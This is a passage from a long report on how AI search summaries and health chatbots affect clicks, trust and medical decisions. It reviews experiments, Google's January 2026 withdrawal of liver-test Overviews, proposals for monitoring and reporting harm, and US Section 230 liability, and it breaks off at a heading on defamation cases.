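Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is the best public record of what people do on a page with an AI Overview. It covers 900 US adults who agreed to let software track their browsing in March 2025. They ran 68,879 different Google searches on all subjects. Pew repeated the searches in April, and 18% produced an Overview.

| What the person did next | Pages with an Overview | Pages without |
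|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a page cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In most of the other visits, people then searched Google again or went to an unrelated site. Pew's figures are slightly imprecise because Google may have shown an Overview in March but not in April, or the reverse, and because Pew counted a session as over once the person had left the browser for five seconds.

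The gap between searches with and without an Overview might also come from the searches themselves, since Overviews appear more often for questions and long searches. Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The gap remained after they accounted for the wording and length of each search and each person's habits. For a plain phrase, an Overview roughly halved the odds of a click on a result, though the gap in clicks narrowed as searches got longer. An Overview also raised the odds of ending the session by about 60% for a phrase but only about 20% for a question, because people who type a question tend to stop after one page anyway. Many health searches are questions, so Pew's headline figures may overstate what an Overview changes for them. Neither analysis reports health searches separately.

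The browsing record is hard to reconcile with Annenberg's survey, in which most health searchers said they often follow links. However, the record covers all subjects and counts page visits instead of people.

SparkToro, an audience research company, more recently estimated that up to 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. SparkToro and Pew classify searches differently, so comparing their figures doesn't show a trend.

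### Hiding the Overviews

Chapekis and her colleagues point out that their data can't prove cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment that can. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on a desktop computer to install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up. It changed nothing for 396 and sent the other 295 to AI Mode for every search.

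Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, the Overviews cut clicks by 38%, from an average of 0.61 websites among people whose extension had deleted the Overview to 0.38 among people who saw it. They raised the share of searches with no click from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches without an Overview, which is good evidence that nothing else about the extension caused the difference. According to PPC Land, a June 2026 revision changed the estimated drop in clicks to 39.8%.

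The drop in clicks came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. In those searches, people clicked through to an average of 0.32 sites with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When Google placed the Overview lower down, the averages were 0.68 and 0.69. But Google chose the positions, so the kinds of question that get a top Overview may explain part of this difference. Overviews also reduced clicks more among people over 37, the median age, than among younger people.

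In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. They also found that people who clicked through to a website spent about as long there whether or not they had seen an Overview.

People didn't miss the Overviews. At the end of the two weeks, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5. Over 95% of each group either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure. Operators who justify summaries by the time they save should take this seriously, because people who lost something valuable would probably have given lower ratings. But a single rating of two weeks' searching is a crude measure, and someone misled by an Overview may still be satisfied.

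The AI Mode group clicked through to 0.36 sites per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as normal, and gave lower ratings, between 2.9 and 3.2. Many in the group removed the extension or found ways round it. Those who stayed had to use a chatbot even to find a shop's website, so their ratings are a poor guide to what people think of AI Mode when they choose it.

People who read only the Overview miss whatever it leaves out, and in the audit against doctors' criteria it left out a lot. Not clicking through to a source is harmless in itself, and two sentences can be enough for a question such as how long a cold lasts.

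### When a summary takes one side

A summary can also change what people think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed 2,004 US adults an imitation Google page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on the benefits, four on the harms and four that were neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. About 400 people saw a page with no summary.

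Participants then used six-point scales to rate the product or practice, their likelihood of using it and their support for a related policy. The table shows the average shift towards the position the summary supported, compared with people who saw no summary.

| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points | 0.40 points |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
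| View on the policy | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The researchers report that summaries influenced all three outcomes, which is true when the two kinds are combined. On their own, the benefits-only summaries clearly changed only attitudes. The difference between the two kinds could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that warnings persuade people more than praise does. The effects were also small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for attitudes.

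The summaries contained only information from the results below them, and people spent about as long on pages with a summary as on those without, so selection and emphasis alone must have caused the shift. In the raw milk example, the benefits-only summary listed help with digestion, fewer allergies, a stronger immune system and better nutrition. It left out the risk of infection, which is why dairies pasteurize milk. Someone reading an Overview that omits a warning is in a similar position, even if the omission wasn't meant to persuade anyone.

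Summaries that mentioned only benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject. Xu, Dash and colleagues found that placing a summary at the top instead of the middle had a slightly larger effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or views on policy.

The experiment probably overstates the influence of real Overviews, which are rarely this one-sided deliberately. Participants also couldn't click on anything, and they answered the questions immediately afterwards. The experiment did not track whether they later drank raw milk.

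### Links make people trust an answer

In an experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated how trustworthy ChatGPT's short answers were. Depending on the group, the answers came with no links, one link or five. For some people, the links came from other participants' questions and were unrelated to the answer.

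Answers with links got higher ratings than answers without, and five links did no better than one. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones. People could see a link's address by holding the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links (9.8%). Of the people who had links, 42% checked at least one during the session. Many people check links occasionally but not for most answers, which may explain why so many tell pollsters that they follow links while the browsing record shows so few clicks.

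The people who checked an answer's links trusted that answer less. The links may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, but the experiment can't rule out the first.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. It used text from real AI Overviews on nine questions, one about how often adults need vaccines and most of the others about politics. People who believed that AI had written the text trusted it less than people who saw identical text presented as ordinary search results. Adding links raised trust in the AI version, and it made no difference whether the links were accurate, broken or invented.

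The two experiments disagree about bad links, probably because the links were bad in different ways. A random link from another person's question may have an address about football under an answer about asthma, which readers can spot at a glance. An invented link can have a believable address, so readers have to open it to find the problem. Bad links in health Overviews are more like the invented ones, because they usually lead to a page on the right subject that doesn't support the sentence. Such links were common in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, so readers probably put extra trust in many sentences that the linked pages don't support.

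Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that shows how confident the model is in each passage. It lowered trust and people's willingness to share the answer, even where the color meant high confidence. An operator that marks part of an answer as uncertain will therefore probably make readers doubt the rest too. That might be acceptable in a health answer if it sends more people to a pharmacist, but nobody tested whether it does.

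### Copilot against Google for finding services

*Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models* describes a University of Queensland experiment in which people had to produce an answer. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers gave 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, five stories about people in rural areas who needed a health service or a subsidy. In one, Hamid uses a wheelchair after a car crash and wants help with the cost of travel. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants to use Copilot and 50 to use Google. They told the Google group to use a private window to avoid seeing Google's Overviews, which in Australia then appeared only for people who were signed in.

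| Task | Copilot users | Google users |
|---|---|---|
| Find two clinics offering physiotherapy by video or phone | 1.47 found | 1.40 found |
| Find two nearby aged care providers | 1.20 found | 1.12 found |
| Name the service that takes aged care applications | 84% correct | 58% correct |
| List up to six eligibility rules for a travel allowance | 4.67 listed | 3.43 listed |
| Give a phone number for someone who struggles with English | 64% correct | 79% correct |
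| Give the name and address of a mental health center | 53% correct | 69% correct |
| Identify the right travel subsidy for a patient | 86% correct | 80% correct |
| Give contact details for that subsidy | 40% correct | 50% correct |

Copilot users did clearly better on two tasks, naming the aged care service and listing the eligibility rules. The other six differences could be due to chance, though Google users did better on all three tasks that asked for contact details, such as a phone number or address. That makes sense because contact details have to be exact, while a loose paraphrase of an eligibility rule may still be useful.

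The scoring somewhat favored Copilot because the researchers gave points for correct information and took none away for mistakes, so longer answers had more chances to score. The typical answer was 158 characters long among Copilot users and 65 among Google users, perhaps because people could paste in what Copilot wrote. Average scores across all tasks were almost equal, at 68.2% for Copilot and 65.9% for Google.

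Two months earlier, the researchers had pasted the same stories into Copilot themselves, and it scored 58.2%. People using Copilot did about ten points better, perhaps because they asked follow-up questions or checked the sources. But the earlier score is based on only three attempts, and Microsoft may have improved Copilot in between.

Most participants lived in cities and were confident internet users. They needed less help than many people who look for a rural clinic, so the experiment provides little evidence about those who struggle most.

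### Chatbots and medical scenarios in the UK

In the largest experiment on the public's use of chatbots for medical decisions, people using the chatbots did far worse than the chatbots did alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom for the study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, they agreed on the best course of action, using a five-step scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had in mind.

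The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS's. The study ran from August to October 2024, when AI Overviews were still uncommon in the UK, so the control group resembles people searching in 2022 more than people searching now.

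The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups were about equally likely to choose the right next step. Around 43% did, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios directly and asked them the same questions. The table shows whether the correct condition got from the model to the participant.

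| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

Command R+ searches the web before it answers, which makes it the closest of the three to Copilot or AI Mode. Its users did no better than users of the other two.

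### Why good models helped so little

About a fifth to a third of the correct suggestions no longer appeared, probably because participants had not given the model enough information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the person's first message left out important information. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which point to the diagnosis.

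A single detail could change GPT-4o's advice. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Participants left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, compared with about 34% if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, so they had little idea which suggestions to believe. Some went by tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

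The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a person in the UK. Some participants noticed errors and redirected the conversation, so people without medical training can sometimes correct a model.

In the Queensland experiment, by contrast, people improved on the chatbot, probably because the tasks were different. Hamid's story contained everything needed to look up the allowance, and participants could check the answer on a government website. In the UK scenarios, people had to decide which symptoms to mention, and no website could confirm that they had picked the right illness.

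Doctors do this selecting for the patient when they take a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a classic study in which doctors diagnosed 80 new hospital outpatients from the referral letter and the interview, and 66 of those diagnoses matched the final one. The paper argues that the selecting has already been done in test questions for language models, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can do it. People also tend to pass on what friends and relatives think of their symptoms. In a test of ChatGPT Health that the paper cites, the advice in borderline cases often became less urgent when the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms.

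Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are much easier to run could have predicted the results of their experiment with 1,298 people. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict them, and neither did conversations in which a second language model played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. A company that relies on such tests before launch could be badly mistaken about how well its chatbot helps people.

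The three models date from 2024. Current ones would do better when given the scenarios directly, but it is unclear whether their users would too. A model that asked the right questions could recover many of the missing symptoms, and one that gave a single clear recommendation might leave fewer people with the wrong conclusion. An AI Overview, however, asks no questions and works from one search, which is usually shorter than the first messages that so often left out information.

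Participants were also acting as patients, without pain or fear, and were paid £2.25. A real patient can notice new symptoms and describe them in their own words, but may be too frightened to read three paragraphs.

### What people gain

The most obvious benefits of a chatbot are access and speed, since it is free, available at any hour and requires no appointment. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that people in interviews and surveys say they value being able to ask again and getting one explanation fitted to their details instead of pieces from several websites. The paper also notes that ordinary search results can put rare, frightening diseases first and make anxious people feel worse.

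Language models can make medical text easier to read, and a patient can ask what a word means as often as necessary, but readers may have to ask for plain language. Andrikyan and colleagues found that Copilot's answers about medicines needed roughly a college reading level in 2023. The Queensland paper also cites a study in which students researching sunscreen found the work less mentally demanding with ChatGPT than with Google.

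Studies have found fewer gains in what people know or decide. The clearest gains from a search-integrated chatbot came in the two Queensland tasks, where Copilot helped people find out which service to apply to and which rules applied. Not knowing these things is an obstacle to care, so this help may get people treated sooner. Bean and colleagues found no gain, but also no sign that chatbots frightened people into seeking needlessly urgent care.

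Bean and colleagues note that accounts of people who diagnosed themselves correctly with a chatbot are now common, and cite a 2023 newspaper story about a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain. Such stories show that a chatbot can help, but not how often, because the press rarely covers people whom a chatbot misled.

In all these comparisons, the person has somewhere else to look. The control group in the UK could use the NHS website, which is free, well written and familiar to most of them. A chatbot might help more where no such site exists in the reader's language, but the experiments so far don't cover those readers.

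### Health outcomes

No published study appears to have measured whether answers from a search-integrated chatbot make people healthier or sicker. The experiments have measured only clicks, trust, intentions or decisions about imaginary patients. Research on health chatbots in general has a similar limitation. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review published in September 2026, found that the evidence on symptom checking rested largely on what people said they would do, not on whether they followed the advice or sought care. In the experiments it covers, people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. If they behave that way, fewer people will act on an answer than its wording suggests, whether the answer is dangerous or good.

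Studies quoted as evidence of harm often don't measure it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review from October 2026, describes one in which experts and laypeople both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 replies to vague self-diagnosis questions to be correct. That study didn't count misdiagnoses or delayed treatment, as the review points out. The Canadian poll covers harm to real people after AI advice, but it can't show that the advice caused it.

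Outcomes are hard to measure mainly because serious ones are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 people who search about a symptom gets treatment dangerously late, and Overviews raise this to 1.5 in 1,000. To detect that difference reliably, an experiment would need about 80,000 people with Overviews and 80,000 without. Agarwal and Sen had fewer than 400 in each group. Google could run such an experiment on its own users, but it would still have to ask them what happened afterwards or link their searches to medical records.

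Randomized trials have tested chatbots for patients. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports one, though its chatbot is a dedicated health product and not part of a search engine. A smaller study of search could measure what people understand and do before any harm occurs. Researchers could use a browser extension to hide Overviews from half of a group, as Agarwal and Sen did. A week later, they could ask everyone who had searched about a symptom or a medicine what they had understood and whether they had contacted anyone about it. A few thousand people might be enough, because misunderstandings are far more common than injuries.

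## Noticing and correcting wrong answers

Audits find wrong answers in batches, often months after people have read them. Between audits, a search company can correct an answer only if someone notices the problem and reports it to staff who can reproduce it, fix it and check that the fix worked. Outsiders could see most of these steps in January 2026, when Google withdrew its summaries about liver tests.

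### The liver searches of January 2026

No misled patient seems to have reported the problem. Guardian reporters ran the searches, and the British Liver Trust recognized what was missing from the numbers. Someone with liver disease who felt relieved by the same summary would have had no reason to complain.

The Guardian published its findings on 2 January. On 11 January it reported that Google no longer showed an Overview for two searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question with "function" in place of "blood". Gizmodo confirmed this on the morning of 13 January.

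Google had withdrawn the summaries only for the wordings that the Guardian had flagged, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust said that "lft reference range" still brought up a summary. LFT is the usual abbreviation for liver function test, so a patient could easily copy it from a results page. ContentGrip's *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries* reports that the reworded searches later lost their summaries too, and takes this as a sign that Google was removing them reactively. This is weak evidence, because ContentGrip covers marketing and doesn't say who checked the searches or when.

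Google told the Guardian, "We do not comment on individual removals within Search." It said that when Overviews miss some context, it works "to make broad improvements" and takes action under its policies where appropriate. According to *'We work to make broad improvements'* in Tom's Guide, Google also said that many of the Guardian's examples were incomplete, which made it hard to assess the full context. Its clinicians had reviewed them against the US National Academy of Medicine's framework for credible sources.

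That framework appears to be the academy's 2021 guidance on identifying credible sources of health information, which was written for social media. It can help a reviewer judge an answer's sources, but not what the answer leaves out. Google also pointed to a source when it defended the pancreatic cancer answer, saying that it cited Johns Hopkins University and that the question of fatty foods was "nuanced depending on the patient's individual situation".

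Google did not explain what the broad improvements were, so nobody outside the company can check them. Tom's Guide's reporter found that the vaginal cancer Overview was still up but now made the right distinction about Pap tests. Google may have fixed it, or the reporter may have seen a better version by chance. In its statements, Google also didn't mention the people who had already read the withdrawn summaries.

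### Why blocking a phrase doesn't fix the error

People can ask about liver results in many ways. If there are five common names for the test, four ways to say "normal range" and six ways to begin the question, there are 120 possible wordings, and blocking two leaves 118. Software that also blocks close variants will catch more, but "lft reference range" shares only one word with the blocked searches.

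The underlying error was listing normal values without explaining how they vary or what a normal result can miss. Google's software could make the same mistake about thyroid, kidney or iron tests, even if Google blocked every search about the liver.

| What the company changes | What improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One search phrase | That exact wording | Rewordings, and the same error about other tests |
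| A whole topic | Every search the software recognizes as being on that topic | Good answers on the topic disappear too |
| A cited page | Answers that relied on the page | The model can still misuse good pages |
| The model's instructions or training | Possibly the whole class of errors | Answers to unrelated questions may get worse |

Blocking a phrase still makes sense as a first step, because it is quick and unlikely to harm other answers. The company then has to work on the wider class of errors. To check that work, a tester needs reworded versions of the search, the same question about other blood tests, and some questions that Google previously answered well, in case the fix has made those answers worse. The tester also has to repeat the check whenever the company changes the model, which Google did several times in 2026.

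### Reproducing an answer that changes

The Guardian found that identical searches could produce different summaries at different times. This makes a wrong answer hard to document, because a staff member who gets a complaint may type the same words and see a good answer.

Suppose a search gives the wrong answer a certain share of the time and each attempt is independent. The table shows how often a tester would miss the problem.

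| Share of searches with the wrong answer | Chance of missing it in five attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

An error that appears 1% of the time would mislead up to 10,000 of every million people who run the search, but a tester who ran it five times would almost certainly miss the error and close the complaint. After a fix, thirty searches without the error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

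A screenshot is the obvious way to save an answer, but it may be incomplete or fake. When odd Overviews spread online in May 2024, some people made up screenshots, according to Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*. Google therefore has good reason to want more evidence than a screenshot. But ordinary readers can't supply much more, and Google is best placed to know exactly what its software displayed.

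A reader can save the whole expanded page and note the exact wording, the time, the country and whether they were signed in. This record may still not include the sources. In late October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Dropping Citations Cards From AI Overviews* that Google seemed to be testing Overviews on desktop computers without the card that links to sources.

Researchers avoid some of these problems with software that runs searches and stores the results. Xu and colleagues built their own crawler, and Agnoli and colleagues published annotated code for every stage of their audit and invited others to collect new data with it. A regulator or charity could use such tools to run the liver question 300 times a month. The tools would record only what Google shows a script from now on, so they couldn't help a patient prove what appeared in an Overview last January.

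### Harm that leaves no record

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argue that most harm from AI health advice never becomes known. They write that no record exists outside the company, users have no channel for reporting the harm, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences.

A 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride out of his diet. He replaced the salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His doctors learned about ChatGPT only after days of treatment, once he was well enough to explain what he had done. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never found out exactly what the chatbot had told him.

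To hold anyone accountable for such a case, someone has to connect the injury to a particular answer. DeVerna and colleagues see two obstacles. Only the user and the company that runs the chatbot can see the exchange, and a fluent, confident answer gives the user no sign of a mistake, so errors that would otherwise lead to complaints go unreported. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures may never link a late diagnosis to that conversation. By contrast, a doctor's advice is recorded in the patient's notes, and a misleading advertisement remains visible to regulators.

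The argument fits private conversations better than AI Overviews. Anyone can run a search again, and several teams have measured Google's answers by doing so. Google (2026) says its monitoring uses user feedback, usage logs, automated systems, human reviews, and signals from social media and "trusted partners". The AI Incident Database and the OECD also keep public lists of incidents, though both include the 2024 Copilot study, in which no patient was hurt.

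DeVerna and colleagues are right about consequences, however, because outsiders can count wrong answers but not the people who acted on them. Harm from an Overview may be harder to trace than harm from a chat. The man with bromide poisoning knew that he had asked an AI, but someone who read a summary above the search results may remember only that they "looked it up".

In early November 2026, Liver UK, formerly the British Liver Trust, announced that it had signed an open letter to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with other charities including Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation (Liver UK, 2026). The charities want safety standards for AI-generated health information and proper monitoring of its effects on patient safety and health inequalities.

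The charity's figures show why monitoring matters, but they can't replace it. More than a third of people aged 18 to 24 know someone who came to serious harm after a health decision based on false or misleading information, but this figure covers false information of every kind, and several people may be thinking of the same person. A more useful figure here is that six in ten UK clinicians say they have had to correct misinformation generated by AI. If so, many clinicians could file reports to a reporting system.

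### How side effects of medicines get reported

DeVerna and colleagues want reports about AI health advice to work like reports about medicines. A doctor or patient who suspects a side effect can report it to the regulator, and manufacturers in the US and the EU must by law pass on the serious cases they hear about. By collecting these reports, the regulator can spot patterns that no single doctor could have seen.

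One common method compares proportions. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a drug and 20 of them (10%) mention liver damage, compared with 2% of the reports about all other drugs. The ratio is 5, which is a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove that the drug damages the liver, because patients who take it may already be at higher risk, or a news story may have prompted more reports. But the regulator can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people take the drug.

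Comparing reports across subjects would be valuable for chatbots because it does not require knowing how many people read each answer, which only the companies know. If 10% of the reports about blood-test answers involved delayed care, compared with 2% for other subjects, an investigator would have a reason to examine every answer about blood tests. This method looks for classes of errors, which Google's removal of two phrases did not address.

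Reports about AI answers would be harder to collect, though.

| | A side effect of a medicine | A wrong answer in a search engine |
|---|---|---|
| What the person was exposed to | A named product, the same in every box | Text that may differ on the next search |
| What the doctor knows | Usually has a list of the patient's medicines | Rarely knows what the patient searched for |
| What draws attention | Often a new symptom | Often nothing, if the answer was falsely reassuring |
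| Who has to report | The manufacturer, for serious cases | Nobody has an equivalent duty, according to DeVerna and colleagues |

The second row is the easiest to change. BMJ's *Invisible prescribers* (2025) suggests that clinicians ask patients what they have read online. This one question would reach some of the many patients who never bring up what they found.

Doctors report only a small share of the side effects of medicines, and the reports are often incomplete. A similar system for reporting wrong AI answers would probably catch an even smaller share of errors, but it could still catch those that affect many people in the same way. It would be much worse at catching rare errors or those that do harm years later.

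### Testing the recommendations

DeVerna and colleagues first recommend that people have a right to see their own health exchanges with an AI system, so they can show them to a doctor. Storing these exchanges would cost little. Overviews in the audit by Agnoli and colleagues averaged 283 words, so the text of a billion overviews would take up roughly two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

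Keeping a complete history of what someone read about pregnancy or HIV threatens their privacy and could harm them if a partner or employer saw it. A search engine could instead offer a button that saves a dated copy of an answer, so the user decides what to keep. But the man who took bromide had no reason to save the advice when he read it. To help people who discover harm late, the company has to keep records by default and decide how long to keep them.

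The second recommendation is that companies disclose how their models handle health questions, including worrying exchanges that they flag internally. This would mainly take expert time. Microsoft's tools handle more than 50 million health questions a day. Spending one minute on each would take over 100,000 clinicians working eight-hour days, or about 833,000 hours in total. If software flagged one answer in 1,000, about 100 clinicians could review the flagged answers. But the result would then depend on the software, which could easily fail to flag a list of correct liver values that lacks a needed caveat.

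DeVerna and colleagues also note that companies would decide for themselves what counts as harm and would have little reason to report it. Drug regulators handle the same conflict of interest by making reporting compulsory and taking reports directly from doctors and patients, and an AI reporting system would need to do both.

DeVerna and colleagues' third recommendation is direct and continuing access for independent researchers, across languages and populations. The European Union already requires very large online platforms to give researchers access to data, but they say compliance has fallen well short. They also warn that health data would need strict rules about who sees what. However, much of what an auditor needs contains no personal information, such as which model wrote an answer, when it last changed, and which health searches the company has blocked, so a company could release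 it without exposing users.

They also want platforms to treat health questions as a separate category and answer them only from sources that professional medical societies have vetted. They complain that platforms now treat a question about chest pain the same way as one about restaurant hours. That complaint is too strong for Google, which says it holds health sources to a higher standard, though the BMJ article casts doubt on whether this extra scrutiny covers Overviews.

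Limiting answers to vetted sources would have kept out the invented disease bixonimania, and the clinical tools that search medical literature did best in the study of doctors' cases. But no organization could vet the whole web, so people with rare conditions might get no answer at all. Vetting also would not have solved the pancreatic cancer problem if, as Google says, that Overview already cited Johns Hopkins.

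DeVerna and colleagues also advise users to consult original sources, but admit that most people are poorly equipped to judge medical content. The next section covers their proposals on liability.

### Google's framework of November 2026

*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) is Google's fullest public account of how it evaluates health AI. All but two of its authors work for Google. The researchers start with what people are trying to do, such as checking symptoms or understanding a new diagnosis, and identify what could go wrong with each one. For checking symptoms, the main risk is that the answer omits a warning sign that calls for urgent care.

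Evaluators judge answers for accuracy, safety and usefulness. They use multiple-choice tests, automated grading by a second model, and review by human experts, some of whom try to make the system fail. They do this while developing the model, while building a product on it, and after release. The automated graders have biases, such as favoring longer answers, so experts have to check their grading. Experts also disagree with each other, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30% to 40% or more.

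Under accuracy, the list of things to check includes whether an answer accounts for different groups or warns that it may not apply to some of them, with age, geography, gender and ethnicity as examples. These are almost exactly the facts that the Guardian said the liver summary ignored. By this standard the summary was inaccurate even if every number in it was right, although Google said in January that its clinicians had found many of the disputed answers "not inaccurate". The framework also treats a missing safety warning as a separate fault from an incomplete answer, and a more serious one.

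The paper recommends looking for problems continuously after a system is released, because waiting for complaints or serious incidents is "unlikely to be sufficient on its own". Real questions differ from test questions, and people change how they ask as they get used to a system. Developers should watch for changes in the system's performance, while the organizations that adopt it check whether people use it safely. That division makes sense when a hospital buys a tool, but no such organization stands between Google and the people who use its search engine, so Google has to do both jobs.

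Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would ideally monitor people's long-term health outcomes too, but say that privacy and data held in separate organizations are obstacles. They set no general pass marks, leaving clinical and development teams to choose thresholds that fit each product's risks. This is reasonable because a note summarizer and a symptom checker can fail in different ways, but outsiders can't tell what threshold an AI Overview has to meet, or whether Google has set one.

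The paper doesn't mention AI Overviews by name or report any monitoring results, incidents, or counts of complaints or withdrawn answers. It calls for "robust mechanisms for independent validation" but leaves setting them up to the field. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Validating Health Information Provided by GenAI*, Google has funded some related work outside the company, including $140,000 for staff support and a publication by an expert panel. Such a panel can recommend how to judge answers, but judging Google's corrections also requires information that only Google has.

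Verily (2026), a health company with its own AI app, argues that nobody can realistically review every conversation as it happens. It suggests that companies instead explain what they monitor and how often, who hears about a problem, how quickly they fix it, and how they use what they learn. Verily has a commercial interest in looking trustworthy, but its suggestions are sensible, and Google's public documents cover mainly the first, in outline. For the liver summaries, Google could publish the date it first heard of the problem, what it changed, how many rewordings it tested and how many still produced a bad answer, all without revealing anything about a user.

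## Who is legally responsible for a wrong answer

If a web page gives a dangerous dose of ibuprofen, its author is responsible for the mistake, and US and EU law largely protect a search engine that merely lists the page. A newspaper that prints the dose is responsible for its own words. Google's AI Overviews resemble both, because Google's software writes the sentences but draws on other people's pages. Courts have begun to decide whether to treat them more like search listings or like Google's own words, mostly in cases about damaged reputations. Even if a court treats Google as the publisher, an injured patient may still lose, since publishers have often escaped liability for bad health advice that they clearly published.

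### Section 230 and generated text

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". So the law's protection for a machine-written answer depends on whether the search company helped to create it.

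For ordinary search results, the law has long favored the companies. The law firm Benesch traces the rule to early rulings that AOL was not liable for defamatory posts by its users and that a dating site was not liable for a fake profile. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, by Goldman, includes an August 2025 ruling that Section 230 generally protects search engines from liability for how they moderate content that others create.

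No court has settled the question for generated summaries. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a law firm's review of the cases, still called it "an issue of first impression". The closest rulings differ. A federal court in California found that X kept its Section 230 protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases about advertising on Meta's platforms, the same court thought that a company's AI tools might contribute enough to an ad for the company to lose that protection, and left the question to be decided on the facts. An appeals court went further, holding that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a child, although a user had made the video.

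Google's best argument is that an Overview condenses what other people have published, much as a featured snippet excerpts it. Crowell & Moring advise companies that their defense is stronger the closer the software stays to organizing existing content. However, in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier (2026) contrasts Overviews with platforms that carry other people's posts and finds Overviews a much simpler case. In a February 2026 opinion piece in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, a writer whose firm was suing Google over a chatbot argued that Section 230 covers information from third parties, not new text from an AI company.

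The critics' reading of the statute seems better, at least for statements that no source contains. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, an estimated 43% of the cited statements in health Overviews lacked support on the cited pages, and Google would struggle to argue that those statements are someone else's information. A faithful summary of a bad page is much easier to defend. Omissions may be even harder to sue over, because courts have long treated decisions about what to leave out as part of a publisher's job. A patient could therefore have a stronger case over an invented sentence that did little harm than over a missing kidney warning.

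Congress could clarify the law but hasn't. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed excluding generative AI from Section 230, and Fortune (2025) reports that an objection from Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill.

### Defamation cases against Google

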